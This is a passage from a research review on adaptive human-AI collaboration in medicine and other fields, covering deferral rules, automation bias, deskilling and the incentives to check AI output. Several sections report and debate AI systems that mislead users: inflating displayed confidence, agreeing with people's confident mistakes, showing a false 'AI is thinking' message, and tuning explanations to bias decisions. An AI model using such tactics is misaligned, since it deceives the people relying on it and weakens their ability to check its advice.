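EDA-L2D's photograph test is closer to human behaviour because Mou and colleagues took the patterns of change from three real annotators. But they chose those three from 2,571 people, only 18 of whom lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. The largest gain came with annotator 454, who failed four of ten attention checks and would not have passed the usual quality filter. A manager might do better to replace such an annotator than to model the decline.

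Mou and colleagues then replayed the three annotators' actual answers in place of simulated ones. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with 200 answers per person the last was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike the simulated answers, the real ones also reflect which images a person finds hard. However, the replay did not test how people work with an adaptive system, because the annotators had given their answers years before and without any handovers.

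The pattern of decline in the chest X-ray test came from 117,402 reports by radiology residents. It was based on how closely each preliminary report matched the final version, which is only an indirect sign of diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues report that when they scaled this pattern to the range of accuracy seen in real radiologists, the change was too small to alter any decision about who should read an image. They therefore multiplied the swings within each day by six for the general residents and by three for the emergency department, producing simulated experts whose accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. The gains in the table come from these simulated experts and show that the method can follow a person whose accuracy varies that much.

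The simpler version of EDA-L2D did about as well as the recurrent one on the photographs and X-rays. It was also safer when sessions ran longer than in training. When annotator 54's accuracy in the extra steps was ten points lower than expected, the recurrent version fell 1.58 points below the standard system, while the simpler version stayed slightly above it. If people tire on a regular schedule, a hospital might get most of the benefit by using a timetable to decide when the person or the machine handles decisions.

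### What happens to a person who gets fewer cases

The software gets the radiologist's results only for the images it sends her, so it can correct an overestimate of her accuracy more easily than an underestimate.

Suppose a new radiologist is right on 88% of images and the software on 85%. After her first twenty images, the software sends her more only while her record is at least 85%. She has about a one-in-five chance of getting four or more of the twenty wrong through bad luck. Her record would then be 80% or lower, and it would stay there because she would get no more images, even though she is more accurate than the software. A lucky colleague whose true accuracy is 82% would keep getting images until his record fell below 85%. Over many readers, this kind of rule takes too much work away from people.

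FALCON avoids the problem of locking in an unlucky record because it does not use the person's results. Its inputs are the image and the number of images read so far, so it treats any two radiologists who have read forty images as equally tired, even if one of them is still reading well.

Fewer cases also mean less practice, but these simulations could not have shown any resulting loss of skill. FALCON's simulated person improves by reading only during the warm-up and doesn't get worse when idle. One simulated expert in the hate-speech test improves over the sequence of tweets, whether or not it received the earlier ones. A real radiologist improves by reading images. If the software underestimates her and sends her fewer, her skill may fall until the estimate is correct, and the original estimate would then look right in a later test. A minimum caseload could guard against this.

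The cases that reach the person are also unlikely to be typical. In the Serengeti data, the software was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it handed over. Many of the difficult images were difficult for people too. When Bondi and colleagues showed handed-over images to new participants without the software's prediction, the participants were right on 66.3% of the images the software had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about the same as guessing.

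A record built on the hard cases handed to a person understates her accuracy on ordinary work. A manager who compared that record with the software's accuracy on all images would conclude that she was much worse, even though the software may do no better on the same cases. A fair comparison requires both to assess the same images, either by recording the software's answers on the handed-over cases or by giving the person some of the easy ones. Giving her easy cases would also let her catch some software errors that no human would otherwise see.

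FALCON adds one to its workload count for every case, whatever its difficulty, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases may demand more effort. A radiologist who gets only the difficult images may be more tired after forty than she used to be after forty mixed ones, in which case a fatigue curve from her old working pattern would overestimate her accuracy.

### Handovers to real readers

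Some medical systems refer cases in this way, though mostly without tracking the reader. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes two examples. CoDoC uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to accept the model's reading or refer the image to a clinician. On images for breast cancer and tuberculosis, it improved specificity and needed fewer human readings than workflows in which one or two people read every image. A pneumonia system by Patel and colleagues sends chest X-rays to a group of radiologists when the model's confidence is low. It achieved higher average detection scores than the radiologists or the model alone. Neither system considers how a particular reader is performing that day.

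In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually evaluate handovers by collecting answers from people and from the machine separately, then calculating how accurate the combination would have been. This assumes that a person who knows the machine has declined to decide a case will make the same decision as she would have made without the machine. Two experiments with people tested that assumption, using AI that did not adapt to the individual.

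Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants to judge 80 Serengeti images that the software had handed over. Each participant saw some images with no message, some with a note that the software had deferred, some with its prediction, and some with both. Participants were right on 61.9% of images with only the note, compared with 58.4% with no message. Bondi and colleagues suspect the note made people concentrate harder, but they did not record how long participants took.

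Showing the software's prediction made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, a correct prediction shown on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7. This may be partly because participants came to trust the software too much during practice, when it was right nine times out of ten, compared with half the time in the test. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the specific results to hold for other datasets or uses, but they suggest that a system that hands over a case because its own answer is unreliable should be careful about showing that answer.

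Jabbour and colleagues found a less welcome effect among clinicians. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced predictions likely to be harmful. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one and a few correct ones. No real system could choose so well, but the design isolates how people respond to the message.

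On the conditions where the AI was unreliable, the results were:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of conditions absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of conditions present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. The predictions they saw for other conditions may also have drawn their attention away from the one without a prediction. Bondi and colleagues' participants had only one question to answer, so neither explanation would apply to them.

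The increase in missed treatments appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used an AI decision tool at work. They missed treatments at a rate 13 points higher with AI than without it, compared with 2 points higher for clinicians who had used such a tool. The clinicians who had used one were also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

The comparison with unaided work is less reliable than the one between the two AI groups, because Jabbour and colleagues assigned clinicians to those groups at random but always presented the cases without AI first. They also found a problem with the case selection after collecting the data. Clinicians may also take less care in an online survey than with a patient in front of them.

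If knowing that the AI has deferred really does make clinicians less accurate, a handover rule based on their unaided accuracy can assign a case to the less accurate decision-maker. Clinicians without AI gave the needed treatment 69% of the time, and those who knew that the AI had deferred did so 58% of the time. Suppose a machine would get 63% of such cases right. A rule based on the unaided figure would give these cases to the clinicians, who would get only 58% right. To avoid this, the hospital would have to measure its clinicians' accuracy on cases that come with the same deferral message they will see in practice.

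## Changing advice and explanations to suit the person's predicted response

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who read a message that the AI had deferred made different treatment decisions from those who saw its predictions, even though the message contained no diagnosis. A designer who can predict such reactions can choose a display for its effect. The software then changes the confidence figure, the explanation, the timing of the advice or the advice itself according to how the person is likely to respond, although she still makes every decision.

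Consider the images on which a radiologist and the software disagree about whether there is a fracture, so that one of them must be right. Let m be the share of these disagreements in which the software is right. Once she has seen its advice, her accuracy on these images is

accuracy = m(1 − U) + (1 − m)(1 − O),

where U is her under-reliance (the share of correct advice that she rejects) and O is her over-reliance (the share of wrong advice that she accepts). If both are 40%, she ends up right 60% of the time. A more forceful display might make her accept more advice of every kind, so that U falls to 20% and O rises to 60%. Her accuracy would then rise to 64% if the software is right in 60% of the disagreements, but fall to 56% if it is right in only 40%. A display that simply pushes people to follow advice therefore helps only if the software is usually right when they disagree. A display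 that helps people tell good advice from bad can lower both kinds of error, and it helps in either case.

### Adapting to a person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a system that changes its explanations as a person's trust rises and falls. Participants worked through 30 problems with an AI assistant. For each one they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct answer. They also rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10, and this rating determined how the system presented its next piece of advice.

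Lay participants answered two-option school science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients by choosing among four conditions. Without help, the lay participants were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. One version was right 71% of the time and reported its confidence accurately. Another, which only lay participants used, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

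Before testing any adaptation, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether trust predicted reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These rates cover only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the assistant's. They don't prove that trust caused the errors, because a doctor unsure of her own knowledge might both trust the assistant more and change her answer more often.

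In the first test of adaptation, the system added an argument for its answer whenever trust was 4 or lower. GPT-4o, a language model, had written a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. When trust was low, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower with the arguments than without them, and final accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. Total inappropriate reliance, the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance, fell by 9% to 38%. The largest gains came with lay participants and the overconfident assistant. When the system showed the argument every time, the benefits were smaller, and the doctors became less accurate. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever an argument appeared, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay.

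When trust was 9 or 10, the system instead gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%, and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Here too, showing the counter-arguments every time helped less. With the overconfident assistant, highly trusting participants who always saw them did worse than those who never did, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely. Using both kinds of explanation in one session, each at its own level of trust, worked better than using either alone.

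Changing only the timing also reduced over-reliance. In the science task, highly trusting participants made better decisions when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice. This pause is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. Participants with low trust instead saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking. The message made little difference, and it was untrue because the assistant was doing no extra reasoning.

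In the last experiment, 60 lay participants worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. For half of them, the model adapted its explanations to their trust:

| | No adaptation | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These experiments are among the few in which real people worked with an adaptive system. But the largest gains apply only to moments of very low or very high trust at which the person and the AI disagreed. An explanation can also change a person's later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from a different mix of people than those in another, despite random assignment. Each group had only 20 doctors, so a few of them could have had a large effect on the result. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated error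 rates for each person, they found similar trends, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases to count.

A hospital would also struggle to supply the data this system needs, because radiologists are unlikely to rate their trust after every image and rarely learn the right answer at once. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, using signals such as the assistant's recent accuracy. The best of five methods reached a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust. No method detected low or high trust with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of such moments a method catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. A system relying on these estimates would sometimes give counter-arguments to a person who already doubted good advice.

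If the software is much more accurate than the radiologist, her high trust is justified, and a counter-argument could talk her out of a correct diagnosis. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should compare a person's trust with the assistant's reliability.

### Learning which kind of help to give

Srinivasan and Thomason wrote their own rules for when to show each explanation. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had software learn the rules from data. Their participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each question, the software could offer an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a button to request both, or no help.

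The software took account of the topic of the question, whether the AI's recommendation was right and how well the participant had done so far. It also used a score for "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It learned from the answers of 142 people who had received the different kinds of help more or less at random. Each choice of help earned a reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later.

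"Accuracy later" is the person's performance on a test without AI, and λ sets how much it counts. The software learned to maximise immediate accuracy when λ was 0 and to teach the person when λ was 1.

In an experiment with 316 new participants, the policy of maximising immediate accuracy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Under this policy, participants with a high need for cognition were right on 75% of questions, compared with 59% for people without help and 71.4% for the AI. The gain in accuracy appeared again in a second experiment with 964 participants. In the first experiment, the teaching policy helped people with a low need for cognition learn more than the accuracy policy did, but no more than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Its advantage over the accuracy policy did not recur in the larger experiment.

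It is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from adapting to the person. The software had information about whether each recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The accuracy policy tended to give a recommendation when the AI was right and no help when it was wrong, and its choices did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition. Much of the benefit could therefore have come from withholding wrong recommendations. Even so, participants scored below the roughly 88% that someone would have reached by accepting every correct recommendation and getting 59% of the remaining questions right.

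The two goals can also conflict. In the first experiment, explanations without a recommendation led to more over-reliance than any other kind of help, yet the policy for teaching people with a low need for cognition used them most often. A hospital that used such a system to train a junior radiologist might have to accept more mistakes from her while she learned.

### Overstating the AI's confidence

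An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) questioned whether good advice requires calibration, because people may not use an accurate confidence figure well.

Researchers collected data from 246 people who answered a question, saw advice with a confidence level and could then revise their answer. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for AI advice. People revised their answers about half the time, so the researchers built a two-part model in which one part predicts whether a person will revise their answer and the other predicts by how much.

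They then searched for the confidence display that would give the best final answers from these modelled people. If c is the AI's calibrated confidence in its answer and L = ln[c / (1 − c)], the displayed figure is

1 / (1 + exp[−(αL + β)]).

When α is 1 and β is 0, the display shows the original confidence. A higher β raises all the displayed confidence levels and sets a minimum. For example, when α and β are both 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80% and a confidence of 90% appears as 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

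In simulation, the fitted version of this formula raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested it with 50 new participants from the United States on each of four tasks: dating a painting, identifying a city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm and guessing a person's income level. Accuracy improved on nearly all of them. When they repeated the painting and city tasks in the United Kingdom, the final accuracy of people who saw inflated confidence figures was 5.2 percentage points higher than that of people who saw the original figures.

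Everyone in the inflated group saw figures from the same formula, so the AI in this experiment did not adapt to the individual. The experiment also favoured inflation, because the advice was much more accurate than the participants' unaided answers. On the painting and city tasks, the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 64% and 71% for unaided people. The software would have been right in most disagreements, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have helped. Gains were indeed larger on these two tasks than on the two with less accurate advice. But the behaviour model predicts that people are most likely to revise their answers after advice that is confident and wrong, so inflation also makes the AI's mistakes more persuasive.

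Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use. They did not test it on experts or study what happens as people get used to the inflated figures.

### Choosing advice that agrees or corrects

A system can also change the answer it recommends to keep a person's trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. A radiologist who has seen the software reject several of her confident readings may later ignore it on an image where she needs help.

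The system contains two models. One learns to agree with people on cases where they are confident, and the other learns to give the correct answer where they are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the person the answer from whichever model is more confident. This rule works without measuring the person's confidence at the time.

Amin and colleagues assume that people keep their own answer whenever their confidence is above a threshold. Below it, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the rate at which it agrees with them on the cases they are confident about. Suppose a radiologist is confident about half her images and gets 90% of those right, but only 50% of the rest. An AI is right on 80% of the images she is unsure about, but disagrees with her on 40% of the ones she is confident about. She therefore follows it 60% of the time when she is unsure, and gets 68% of those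 images right. If the AI were still right on 80% of the uncertain images but disagreed with her on only 5% of the confident ones, she would follow it 95% of the time when unsure and get 78.5% of those images right. Her accuracy over all the images would rise from 79% to about 84%.

Amin and colleagues tested the system on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the people, using error patterns and confidence estimates from a pilot study with 4,644 human answers. A simulated person working alone was right 65.1% of the time.

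| System | AI alone, % correct | Simulated person with AI, % correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard AI | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Agree-or-complement system | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The simulated team was six percentage points more accurate with the new system than with a standard AI. But the new system alone was right 82.6% of the time, so removing the person would have raised accuracy by a further 7.5 points. Amin and colleagues had stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that the person could still contribute.

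These results depend heavily on the assumed behaviour. The simulated people never change a confident answer, so the AI loses nothing by agreeing with their confident mistakes. Real people may be more open to correction. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' data, people who revised their answers moved furthest when confident advice contradicted them. If a radiologist confidently clears an image that contains a tumour, an accurate AI might make her look again, while the agreeing model would probably confirm her mistake. Its agreement would also give her no independent check on her reading, which matters for human oversight.

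An experiment with people would have to test whether agreement on easy cases makes them follow advice on hard ones, and measure how many confident errors the agreeing model leaves uncorrected.

### Explanations that steer people

A model that predicts how people respond to an explanation can be used for harmful purposes as well as helpful ones. Li and Yin (2024) tested both uses in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Each participant did one of four tasks: judging whether a person had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Some participants saw AI recommendations with standard explanations. Others saw the same recommendations with explanations that the researchers had tuned to move participants towards a particular decision.

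When Li and Yin tuned the explanations to help, people made significantly more accurate decisions in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where participants with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers tuned the explanations to cause harm, people's decisions became less fair to particular groups, such as women or Black defendants. This effect was significant on at least one measure of fairness in three tasks, and the evidence was weaker in the fourth.

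People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, whether the changes were meant to help or to harm. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence, because the researchers did not ask participants to pick out altered explanations. People who know that some explanations are false might also be better at spotting them. Still, a hospital couldn't rely on user satisfaction to reveal that a supplier was steering its staff.

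Li and Yin tuned the explanations to how people typically respond, without adapting them to each participant. Their results show that steering can work without a personal profile, but they don't show how much more effective it would be with one.

An explanation meant to help can still be a form of steering. The helpful explanations in Li and Yin's experiment raised accuracy, but like the harmful ones, they no longer showed how the AI had reached its recommendation. The arguments that GPT-4o wrote for Srinivasan and Thomason didn't record the assistant's reasoning either, but they were about the patient's symptoms, so a doctor could check them against the case and reject a bad one. Participants in Li and Yin's experiment had no similar way to check which details had mattered to the AI.

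### The argument over benign miscalibration

Benign miscalibration means showing people an inaccurate confidence figure to improve their decisions. It exploits variation in how people respond to improve the joint result of the person and the AI, but it may do so by prompting a response that the person would not give if she knew the real figure.

The argument for altering the confidence figure that software displays is that an honest figure can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a radiologist feels 80% sure of her answers on a set of images but gets only 64% of them right. She follows the software only if it shows a confidence more than ten points above hers. The software is right on 75% of these images. If it shows 75%, she keeps her own answers and is right 64% of the time. If it shows a false figure of 91%, she follows it and is right 75% of the time, which is better for her patients. Vodrahalli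 and colleagues describe their adjustment as a nudge that helps people take in a probability they would otherwise misjudge.

The main objection to changing the confidence that the software shows is that a radiologist can no longer combine it correctly with what she knows herself. Suppose the software's true confidence in a fracture is 70%, but she has an earlier scan, unavailable to the software, that cuts the odds of a fracture to a third. Combining the two correctly gives a 44% chance of a fracture, so she should reject the advice. If the software shows 90% instead, the same calculation gives 75%, and she accepts the advice because the number she was shown is false, although her reasoning is correct.

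Radiologists also use their confidence in a reading to decide whether to order further tests. A radiologist who is 91% confident in a reading may skip a test that she would have ordered at 75%. An experiment that scores only the initial reading would count this as a success if the reading was right, and would not measure the harm from the skipped test if it was wrong.

People also differ in how much they rely on advice, so an adjustment that corrects the average person's under-reliance will make things worse for someone who already accepts too much. The software could raise the confidence figures for one radiologist and lower them for another, but two colleagues discussing the same image would see different numbers for the same advice. The adjustment might also lose its effect over time. A radiologist who learns from feedback that readings marked 90% are right only 70% of the time may start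 to discount every figure, including the accurate ones. Participants in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice such a gap.

The objections to inflating the software's confidence are stronger when the person has useful information of her own. Inflation works best when she has none and the software is much more accurate, but then letting the software decide would usually work even better. In the painting task, people who saw the original confidence figures got 75.5% of their final answers right, while the advice was right about 90% of the time. If a hospital keeps a radiologist in the process because she has information that the software lacks, she needs accurate confidence figures to use it well. Training her to judge her own accuracy, or explaining what the software's figures mean, would address the same problem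 without misleading her.

### Whether disclosure would remove the benefit

Srinivasan and Thomason encourage designers to tell users that an assistant is modelling their trust. None of these experiments compared people who knew about the adaptation with people who did not, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain if users knew. That probably depends on how each display works.

A forced pause should still work after disclosure, because the radiologist gets the extra time whether or not she knows why. Counter-arguments should also keep most of their value, since she can still check them against the image. She might read them more carefully if she knows they appear when she has become very trusting. But she might also resent the system's judgement of her, or report lower trust to avoid the interruptions.

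Disclosure is more likely to remove the benefit of inflating the displayed confidence. If the hospital gives her the exact formula, she can work out the original figure, and the benefit should disappear for anyone who does so. If it tells her only that the software adjusts its confidence, she may discount every figure by her own guess. Disclosure may also change very little, because a busy person may still react to a displayed 90% as if it were accurate. The hospital would then have been open about the practice, but she would still be unable to judge the advice.

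With disclosure, a radiologist using the agree-or-complement system would know that it agrees with her confident readings partly by design. She would then have less reason to treat its agreement as a sign of reliability, and might not develop the trust that the agreement is supposed to build.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to see an AI's accurate confidence, inflated confidence, or inflated confidence with an explanation of the adjustment. Participants would need feedback over many sessions and some information that the AI lacks, and the experiment would need to measure their later choices as well as their first answers.

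## Over-reliance, reduced checking and loss of skill

A radiologist who uses the same software for months may check its answers less and less carefully. Checking may stop being worth her time, the software may begin to fail on images where she has learned to trust it, or she may lose the skill needed to check it. Any AI can have these effects. Most of the evidence comes from AI that does not adapt to the person using it, so the effects of adaptation itself must mostly be inferred.

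### When checking stops paying

Suppose it takes a reviewer two minutes to check one output, and a missed error costs her 60 minutes of extra work later. She catches every error in the outputs she checks. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, a check saves her 60p minutes on average, so she gains from checking only when

60p > 2,

which means that more than one output in 30 is wrong. For 100 outputs, the sums are:

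| Error rate | Minutes spent checking | Minutes saved by checking | Net gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| 5% | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 4% | 200 | 240 | 40 |
| 3% | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | −80 |

When the software's error rate is 4%, she checks everything and no errors get through. When the rate falls to 3%, she stops checking and three errors get through, so the finished work is worse even though the software has improved.

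The reviewer's choice not to check makes sense if only her own time counts, because three missed errors would take up less of it than checking would. It becomes a problem when missed errors mostly harm other people. If a missed error takes 60 minutes of her time but does the hospital and its patients harm equivalent to 600 minutes, they would want her to keep checking until only one output in 300 was wrong, but she stops at one in 30.

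Real reviewers also miss some errors when they check, which makes checking less worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors gains from checking only if more than about one output in 21 is wrong. She also has to rely on her own estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such misperceptions affect workers' effort, and therefore whether a more capable AI leads to better joint results.

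An employer could pay people to keep checking, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a manager may rationally delay deploying the AI, let it work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

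Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, worked out how quickly the price rises. Suppose an employer pays R for each correct output. A worker who makes an effort e catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors, at a cost to herself of c(e). Her effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong, so she chooses the level at which

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the extra errors caught and the extra cost from a little more effort. In the simplest case, with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, her effort is R × p. To make her catch half of the AI's errors, the employer must set R at 5 when the error rate is 10%, and at 25 when it is 2%.

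Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p as errors become rarer. Random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy don't solve the problem. Under any scheme based only on accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit, though the minimum they prove for this general case rises more slowly than 1/p.

These results apply to a worker who weighs only pay against effort. Many radiologists would check carefully because they don't want to harm a patient, and that motive doesn't shrink in proportion to the error rate. Experiments are needed to show how far it can make up for weak incentives.

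### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates had the mathematical ability for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

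He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They did four practice applications alone and eight with the AI, receiving feedback on each. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check. The table adds his estimated effects of each AI to the average without AI:

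| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and they followed the AI's advice less often. They also scored higher on the 10-point scale, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, although this difference was borderline statistically significant. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance.

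Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the title suggests that good AI makes people inattentive. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the weaker AI made people work harder, but this effect appeared in the time they spent and not clearly in the number of sections they opened.

Popular accounts have overstated Dell'Acqua's results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In fact, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI did slightly better than those with none. That AI would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than either group if it had decided alone, so an employer who wanted only accurate decisions on this task would have no reason to buy the worse one.

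People who put in less effort when an AI helps them don't always over-rely on it. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction but still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar problem among radiologists, who did no better on average with an AI's help even though the AI outperformed about three-quarters of them.

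### When the errors move

People who work with an AI learn over time where it fails, which lets them check selectively. Suppose an AI misreads ten medical images in a hundred, and all ten show metal implants. A radiologist who has noticed this checks every image with an implant and catches all ten errors. The developer then releases an update that misreads only five images in a hundred, none of which shows an implant. If she keeps checking only the images with implants, five errors reach patients where none did before.

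In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem and introduced the idea of compatibility, or how well an update fits what users have learned from the earlier version. In tests on three high-stakes domains, standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues proposed retraining the AI with an extra penalty for errors that the earlier version did not make. This can reduce accuracy, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an AI that users can predict.

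A software update is a single event that a hospital can announce, but with an adaptive system, the kinds of errors a person sees may change several times a day. In the morning, the system might show a radiologist all its suggestions, and she might learn that it makes more errors on faint fractures. In the afternoon, when it predicts that she is tired, it might handle the faint fractures without showing them to her. The errors she can still catch are then of a different kind, so what she learned in the morning leads her to look in the wrong place. Her colleague may see yet another pattern of errors, so the two of them can't easily warn each other.

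Fitting the AI to the person could also reduce this problem. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends compatibility by tailoring each update to an individual user, so that it avoids new errors on the cases this user meets. In one test, groups of records stood in for users. The best personalised version improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 60.5% for the group labelled "wife" but by only 3.9% for "own-child", and some versions made the balance worse for the second group. The method would suit a radiologist who sees mostly children, for example, if the developer had enough of her cases to learn from. It deals only with updates between versions, so a system that changes its behaviour during the day would need a similar method for those changes.

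### Losing practice

Skill at an unaided task depends on doing it, and a reliable AI leaves a person fewer reasons to. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which credits the result to Singh and colleagues, gives a simple model of how much practice someone needs. A person gains skill at a rate φ by working through cases on which the AI fails, and loses it at a rate γ on cases she doesn't work on herself. If π is the AI's failure rate, the share of cases she must work on to keep her skill constant is

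h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose φ is five times γ. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, she must work on 67% of cases herself. If it fails on 2%, she must work on 91%. The paper treats radiology as an extreme example because the AI is so good, and puts the share at more than 90%.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper shows that if people also learn from checking correct answers, the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless they learn exactly as much from a correct answer as from a failure. But the rise can be tiny. If they learn half as much from a correct answer, the shares in this example become 27% and 28%. A radiologist surely learns something from carefully reading a normal image, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

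The most discussed evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Their main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

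That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so the decline was not due to beginners.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. The introduction of AI also coincided with Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they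 look for polyps, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors were hurrying. The decline was largest at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, which may partly reflect unusually good results in the first period. The study showed no sign that doctors found fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these were rare.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, they may still have been able to find adenomas but put less effort into looking for them, and a hospital might reverse that much faster than a true loss of skill.

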